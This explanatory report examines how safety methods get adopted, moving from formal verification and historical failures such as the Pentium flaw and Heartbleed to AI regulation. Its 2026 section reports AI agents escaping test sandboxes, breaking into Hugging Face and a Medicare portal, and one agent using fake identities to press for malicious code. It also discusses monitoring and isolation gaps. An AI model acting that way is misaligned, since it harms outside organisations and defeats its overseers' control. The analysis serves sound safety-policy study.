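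The biology classifier also let Anthropic sell the model sooner, a commercial benefit that error counts don't measure. Delaney and colleagues had identified the same kind of incentive for research on controlling misaligned models. Users may resent accepting safeguards in exchange for earlier access, particularly if they can't see the safeguards. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" in its safeguards on using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models, and that it would make those safeguards visible.

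### Formal checks sold as a service

Amazon sells a service called AgentCore that lets agent builders use formal methods without writing proofs. Customers can write rules in Cedar, the permissions language that AWS verified. A rule might let a customer service agent issue refunds below $500. The service checks each tool call against the rules before the call runs. Customers can also describe a rule in English, have a language model draft it in Cedar, and then review the draft. Logical analysis can examine a set of rules for every possible request and find, for example, a rule that can never apply. It doesn't prove that the agent will choose sensibly among the actions the rules allow.

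Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks apply to what a model tells people. A customer supplies a document, such as a company's parental leave policy, and the service turns it into logical rules for the customer to review. When a chatbot answers a question about leave, the service translates the answer into logic and checks whether it follows from the rules or contradicts them. The service proves this only for the translated versions, so a mistranslated policy or answer can still lead to a wrong verdict.

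In both products, the customer is still responsible for the rule but needs much less expertise than someone who writes proofs. MTU got a similar benefit when it bought a verified compiler. Amazon sells these services, but availability is only the lowest level of adoption. To measure adoption, Amazon could publish the share of customers' agents that still have rules switched on and blocking actions several months after a trial.

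### Whether proof suits agents at all

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes much stronger guarantees than a check on refunds. The approach has three parts. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave and how its actions could affect them. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

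Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software testing library Hypothesis, disagrees in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but he thinks this proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why. He also considers it hopeless to verify a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, because even small language models are far too large for current tools.

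His most vivid example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics add that predicting the physical world requires accurate data on its starting state, and that buyers would have to confirm that their machine matches the one described in the proof.

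Supporters can answer that a useful guarantee may be much narrower. For example, guaranteeing that a machine can't make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating the human body. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* likewise requires only a world model with enough detail for the specification and the setting.

The two sides are therefore partly talking about different properties. The airline guardrail is a small version of the three-part scheme. Its world model is the ticket database, its specification is the rule about who may cancel, and its verifier is a comparison in code. Nobody has to verify the language model's weights, because the check sits between the model and the tool. The guarantee still depends on the world model being accurate. If the database lists a completed flight as upcoming, the tool will follow the rule and still cancel it.

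"This agent never harms a customer" is harder to specify, because no database records everything that could harm a customer. Hatfield-Dodds has the stronger case on this property, at least until somebody can write the specification. Using AI to make proofs easier doesn't help much with that, since it mostly reduces the verifier's work. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software written by AI could replace general AI. He supports building such software but expects machine learning to outperform it at many tasks, so the risks of machine learning systems would remain.

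The dispute suggests that builders will use proof where their business already keeps precise records of the relevant facts, such as who owns a ticket or how much a refund is worth.

### Costs and overlaps that the tests leave out

Hong and colleagues say most of their guardrails require little engineering effort, but they didn't report how many hours the work took. They had to add inputs to six of the 16 airline tools and six of the eight medical ones. They also left out ten medical rules that code could enforce, because writing them takes expert knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A hospital would need to pay for that expertise. A builder with an older product would also have to find every other route to the same action, and the audit by Dai and colleagues suggests that another route usually exists.

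AgentGuard's 2.5% also leaves out the labour of collecting and reviewing the failures its rules came from. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the number of researchers and engineers working on the company's cybersecurity safeguards doubled in the month before Fable 5's launch, as it moved staff from other teams. The 1% figure for extra computing doesn't include their time.

The experiments also omit maintenance costs, because each one runs a single version of an agent for a short period. The airline has to update its guardrail when its refund policy changes. AgentGuard's rules may need more maintenance, since they describe how particular agents behave and a new model may behave differently. Anthropic took several weeks to revise its biology classifier after launch. A builder who compares only running costs will underestimate the cost of all these safeguards, and probably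 by more for the ones that depend on a model's behaviour.

The experiments also provide little evidence of what a safeguard adds to the ones a builder already has. Hong and colleagues compared guardrails with rules in a prompt, and Dai and Wang compared their rules with an unmodified Claude Code. User confirmation was one of the guardrails Hong and colleagues tested, so their results don't show what the other guardrails would add to an agent that already asks for confirmation. Approval controls and sandboxes are already common in open-source agents, so many builders need to know how many of the remaining errors a new safeguard would catch.

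A team could measure what a new safeguard adds by running the same tasks with its existing safeguards alone and then with the new one added. If the existing safeguards are good, there will be few errors to count, so the test will need many runs. Suppose they let through a harmful action in 4% of runs and the new safeguard would halve that. If the runs are independent, the team would need about 1,100 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At AgentGuard's price per run, the computing would cost less than $400. But the team would have about 2,200 runs to read, and Dai and Wang had three people review each of their 600.

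## Incidents and rules as causes of adoption

Builders can leave out a safeguard even when they know what it would prevent, and many engineers believe that only a disaster will then change their minds. Testing this belief requires more than a list of famous failures, because almost any new practice comes after some accident or other.

A convincing case that an incident caused adoption has a dated incident, a later change in practice, and an adopted method that would have caught the fault. It also needs a comparison with similar firms that did not have the incident, because methods get cheaper and better over time and the affected firm might have adopted them anyway.

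Competitors also learn about a disaster, which weakens comparisons between the firm that had it and those that did not. If a competitor adopts the same method soon afterwards, it may also be reacting to the disaster, or both firms may have found the method worth using regardless.

### The Pentium division flaw

In 1994 customers learned that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided numbers incorrectly because entries were missing from a lookup table it used for division. Intel said a script error had dropped five entries. According to the circuit analysis in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a mathematical mistake in the table's definition had left out 16 entries, five of which could cause wrong answers.

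Intel considered the flaw in its chips extremely minor, but after weeks of criticism and mockery it agreed to replace everyone's faulty chips, at a cost of $475 million. Most owners would probably never have noticed a wrong digit, but the offer shifted the loss from them to Intel, which could have prevented it.

Formal verification suits this kind of fault unusually well. Intel estimated that about one random division in nine billion would go wrong, so a tester would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing an error. Engineers who choose test cases by hand have little reason to target table entries they believe the chip can never reach, but a proof has to cover those entries too. Engineers also had a ready-made specification, because a standard for computer arithmetic already defined the correct result of a division.

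Practice changed quickly after the Pentium FDIV bug. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia's article on the bug, reports that it prompted researchers to develop a new kind of model checking in 1996 for circuits like the one that failed, and that Intel used formal verification extensively in later processors. *The Pentium FDIV bug and recall* reports that Intel's stricter process caught several bugs in the Pentium 4 that could have caused a similar incident. Bob Bentley of Intel wrote in 2001 that two of them affected addition and multiplication.

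Firms that hadn't sold the faulty chip changed too. In 1995, Intel's rival AMD had specialists use a theorem prover to check the division algorithm of its K5 processor. That makes it hard to isolate the effect on Intel, but the timing suggests that the replacement bill raised the industry's estimate of what an arithmetic bug could cost. A higher estimate can change a decision, as it did for the invented company whose expected loss rose fivefold. Verification tools were also improving then, so chip makers might have adopted some of them later even without the flaw.

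The Pentium bug is good evidence that an incident can promote formal verification, but Intel's position was unusual. It paid for the failure itself, it couldn't fix the chips with a software update, and its engineers already knew what the right answers were.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996, with four scientific satellites on board. An official inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to the navigation software. The software had tried to convert a number too large to fit into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The main navigation computer and its identical backup both shut down. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, whose flight path never produced such a large value.

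The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor.

A static analyser that tracks the range of each number could have flagged the conversion, but only if it was given the right range. The navigation system's specification left out Ariane 5's flight path, so an engineer who supplied Ariane 4's limits could have obtained a valid proof that the number would never overflow.

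The board concluded that a ground test of the navigation system using the new flight path would have exposed the fault. The accident therefore gave at least as much reason to improve testing as to adopt formal methods, and many of the board's recommendations concerned tests and reviews.

The Ariane 5 failure did help static analysis. Researchers at the French institute INRIA ran an analyser on the rocket's software afterwards, and one of them, Alain Deutsch, later co-founded PolySpace to sell a commercial version. But other European organisations adopted similar methods without such an accident. The developers of Paris's driverless Line 14 proved software correct, and Airbus later checked flight-control software with a static analyser. The accident seems to have brought one tool to market sooner, but it explains much less of the wider use of such tools.

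### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypted much of the web's traffic. A missing length check let anyone read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, which could include passwords and private keys. The faulty code had been in public releases for two years when researchers disclosed the flaw in April 2014.

Coverity had been scanning OpenSSL through a free service for open-source projects, but its analyser missed Heartbleed. To catch the bug, it would have had to detect that a length value came from an outsider and follow that value through complicated code. Vendors limit such guesswork to avoid false alarms. Within days of the disclosure, Andy Chou of Coverity described a new rule that enabled the analyser to find Heartbleed. The rule treats a number as untrusted if the program rearranges its bytes in the way that network data usually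 require.

In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck showed that a free fuzzer, combined with a tool that detects memory errors, could also find the Heartbleed flaw in about six hours. Heartbleed therefore had more to do with how little effort people had put into applying the available methods to OpenSSL than with the limits of those methods.

Money explains much of that. OpenSSL typically received about $2,000 a year in donations, although some of the world's richest companies relied on it. Later in April 2014, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and others each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years to a new Linux Foundation fund, which paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, which continuously fuzzes important open-source projects for free.

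Most of the response to Heartbleed went into people and inexpensive methods. The LibCrypto proofs of 2021 covered code descended from OpenSSL, but they don't count as a change caused by the incident. They covered encryption algorithms, whereas Heartbleed was in the code that handles connections, so the same proofs would have missed it if applied to OpenSSL in 2012.

### The Morris worm

Some serious incidents barely change how engineers work. In November 1988, for example, the Morris worm spread to thousands of computers, a substantial share of the early internet. One of the programs it exploited accepted more text than it had room to store, an error called a buffer overflow. Programming languages that prevent this error by checking lengths automatically already existed.

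The best-known result of the Morris worm outbreak was a new centre at Carnegie Mellon University for coordinating the response to future incidents, but programmers mostly kept writing C code without automatic checks. The Code Red worm exploited a buffer overflow in 2001, as did SQL Slammer in 2003. A missing length check caused Heartbleed a quarter of a century after the Morris worm.

Administrators at universities and research centres did most of the cleanup, and no software maker faced a bill like Intel's. Rewriting existing programs in a safer language would have cost far more than Coverity's new rule. Who pays for a disaster and how much the remedy costs may therefore predict adoption better than the size of the disaster.

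### The agent breaches of 2026

Incidents with known dates now exist for AI agents too. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained limited private data and some of the company's credentials, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

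The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the access to a misconfiguration that left an outside testing environment connected to the internet.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a problem in one of its own tests. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting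 harm but acknowledged that in several cases the only protection was someone's vigilance.

The breach of an Australian government website happened before all of these but became public last. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released to parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

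| Incident | Safeguards missing at the time | Changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | The usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models | Immediate reporting of data incidents, and a system for stopping agents |
| Hugging Face, July | Safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and monitoring of the models' reasoning | A two-week pause in some training, stronger isolation, much wider monitoring |
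| Anthropic's three cases, reported in July | Checks that the environment was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene | A classifier that blocks escape attempts, stronger isolation, conditions for outside testers |
| AISI's test, July | Fine-grained network controls and live monitoring | Work on adding both, and a rule that staff must justify internet access |

An incident can change practice only after someone notices it. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach only in August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. It then took almost another month to email the Australian agency, at an address meant for security tips from the public. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's Jason Kwon told Australian lawmakers in October that the company now reports such incidents immediately and has an "immediate intervention"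 system. Faster reporting addresses what went wrong after the breach. The wider monitoring that might have prevented the breach resulted from the Hugging Face incident, which happened later but became known sooner.

### Warnings that changed little at OpenAI

OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By 4 July, agents had put so much load on an internal service that it stopped working.

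The security team then opened an incident, removed exposed credentials, blocked one known route and rebuilt the service. The tests resumed, and by 8 July agents had internet access again. The people leading the response hadn't understood what the earlier warnings meant, so they repaired one system and left the wider safeguards unchanged.

OpenAI's two responses can be compared because it had the same kinds of agent and the same safeguards available in early and late July. It made a narrow repair after the outage, but paused training and changed its rules after the Hugging Face breach. By then there was an outside victim and worldwide publicity, and OpenAI better understood what its agents had done. On 4 August a group of US state attorneys general (2026) also threatened "decisive action" against the company. The comparison can't show which of these factors mattered most, but the failure of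 an internal service plainly wasn't enough to make OpenAI pause training or change its rules.

OpenAI's changes took substantial resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. A lab that monitored everything at that rate would get about 17% less work from the same amount of computing. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two-week pause ended.

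OpenAI took these measures partly because of the incident and partly because it had early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its own safety framework. Because of that evidence, it required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. It might have adopted some of the other measures because of Astra's abilities even without the Hugging Face incident.

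Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April, before the incidents, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It did this because its models were becoming more capable and its own use of agents was growing, rather than in response to a breach. But the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. After the incidents in July, Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and added live monitoring to them. For a careful company, incidents may therefore do more to reveal neglected parts of its safety work than to prompt it to start that work.

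The evidence does not include a developer that ran similar tests, found no breach and published what it did next. Anthropic appeared to be one until it searched its records and found a breach. If developers without a breach also moved to live monitoring in August, publicity or growing capabilities would explain the change better than direct experience of a breach.

Some of the announced changes were also still plans. In August, AISI was building its new network controls, and OpenAI said it would review its approach to outside testing over the coming weeks. A promise made soon after an incident is weak evidence that the change will be in regular use a year later.

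The first round of changes did not resolve the problem. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) records that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in late September, after its review found that agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways. Two days later, the company delayed the release of a new model because its researchers had safety concerns.

### Methods that already existed

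More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff contributed to the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It concludes that established methods based on prompting, fine-tuning, adversarial testing and monitoring could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents, though its summary says "many" instead of "some". It calls for stronger incentives and accountability, and for research into why organisations fail to apply the safeguards they have.

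The contributors met in May 2026, so their judgement concerns earlier incidents, including the spread of AI-generated sexual abuse material. Bengio and colleagues describe the science on this problem as comparatively mature and identify the main constraints as standardisation, adoption and making safeguards hard to remove.

The summer's breaches mostly support the same judgement. OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning during much of their training and in most internal coding work, but not in the tests that went wrong. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Anthropic ran real-time monitoring on some risky evaluations. Each organisation was using the relevant method elsewhere, so none of them can have left it out because they didn't know about it.

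OpenAI later tested its existing safeguards on the failed tests. In a new evaluation based on the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

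The monitoring result is probably too favourable because it reflects the current monitors, which OpenAI improved during the investigation to better detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. Alerts also help only if somebody acts on them, and the staff who received the June alert let the test continue. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Similarly, human reviewers at Anthropic sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. Engineers at Google and Facebook treated static analysis warnings in much the same way.

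Better isolation alone might not have been enough at OpenAI either. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a service connected to the sandbox. A second layer of defence was the more realistic protection, and OpenAI had one available.

These organisations lacked an up-to-date estimate of the risk. AISI had accepted open internet access when models were weaker and admits it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary. In the break-even model, the expected loss had risen while the decision stayed the same.

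This conclusion applies best to organisations with large safety teams. A small company may never have heard of live monitoring, and it won't necessarily learn from news of a breach which safeguard it needs. Gao and colleagues found that developers' concerns match recorded incidents poorly.

### Credit towards certification

A rule can create demand for a safety method even among companies that see no benefit in being safer. Dodds of Galois describes a high-assurance manufacturer that had no use for a more correct product but wanted help with its compliance tests. Writing the tests by hand wore down its engineers, slowed releases and made projects hard to staff. A formal methods firm could have made the sale if its proofs had counted in place of some of those tests.

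DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, has had a supplement on formal methods since 2011. It lets developers use proofs to meet some objectives that would otherwise require testing, and explains how. The European railway standard gives the suppliers behind the railway proof projects a similar incentive to use proofs.

The standards built on existing practice. Airbus was using proofs in place of some tests on A380 software before the supplement appeared. Committees often write down what leading companies have shown to be workable. A standard then reduces the risk for the next company, which no longer has to persuade an assessor to accept an unfamiliar kind of evidence. For agents, this suggests that early adopters of safety methods and regulators may depend on each other.

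Suppliers, like governments, can impose rules. After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, testers should use a sandbox with no internet access and check it before each evaluation. They should also tell the model what is out of bounds and monitor it as it works. Anthropic resumed outside cybersecurity testing with these practices in place. A testing company that wants early access to the models now has a commercial reason to adopt the practices, whatever it thinks of the risk.

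### Regulation of AI developers

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which most agents rely on. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

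A potential fine on that scale could justify many safeguards that a company would otherwise reject. But it's too early to measure the effect of the potential fines, and the timing makes it hard to separate from that of the incidents. The Commission's powers began 12 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach and two days before the attorneys general wrote to the company. OpenAI and Anthropic attribute their August changes to the incidents and the growing abilities of their models, though a company may prefer to give those reasons rather than say it feared a fine.

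The Act may not cover the settings in which the breaches happened. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was for internal use only. OpenAI intended its tests to stay in an isolated environment, but the agents ended up on another company's servers, so lawyers could argue about whether the exemption covers those tests. Mehta (2026) concludes in *Out of Bounds* that the incident exposed deep flaws in AI regulation as well as in the labs' own security.

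Some advocates of regulation think that voluntary safety methods could be counterproductive. They assume that safety checks slow a lab down, and that labs with better models improve faster because they attract more investment and can use those models in their own research. When researchers publish a safety method, cautious labs lose time by adopting it, while reckless labs ignore it and pull ahead. The leading lab could then be less careful than if the method had never existed. A rule requiring every lab to use the method would remove the advantage of ignoring it.

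How far this argument applies depends on how much computing a method takes and how much it reduces task success. Monitoring that takes 20% of the computing it covers could put a cautious lab at a real disadvantage. Anthropic's newer classifiers add about 1%, and the guardrails in Hong and colleagues' tests didn't reduce task success, so a lab would lose little by adopting them even if its competitors didn't. The argument also leaves out what a lab loses when its safeguards fail. OpenAI lost time when it paused training because its safeguards had gaps. A reckless lab may not stay ahead for long if it keeps having to stop, although that depends on somebody discovering its breaches.

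Anthropic accepts part of the argument. It says it can put safety before speed in its own decisions, but that keeping competitors from racing to the bottom needs coordination between governments and industry.

Critics of regulation reply that companies may learn to satisfy the rules without becoming safer. The high-assurance manufacturer, for example, treated compliance and reliability as almost unrelated. In another case, the OpenSSL project maintained an encryption module certified for use by the US government, but the certification did not protect against Heartbleed, which was in code outside the module.

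This objection applies to badly designed rules more than to rules in general, because what companies produce depends on what an assessor accepts as evidence. If a regulator asks whether a company has a monitoring policy, the company will write one. But the company needs working monitoring and staff who respond to it if an inspector can trigger a harmless test alert without warning and time how long the staff take to stop the agent.
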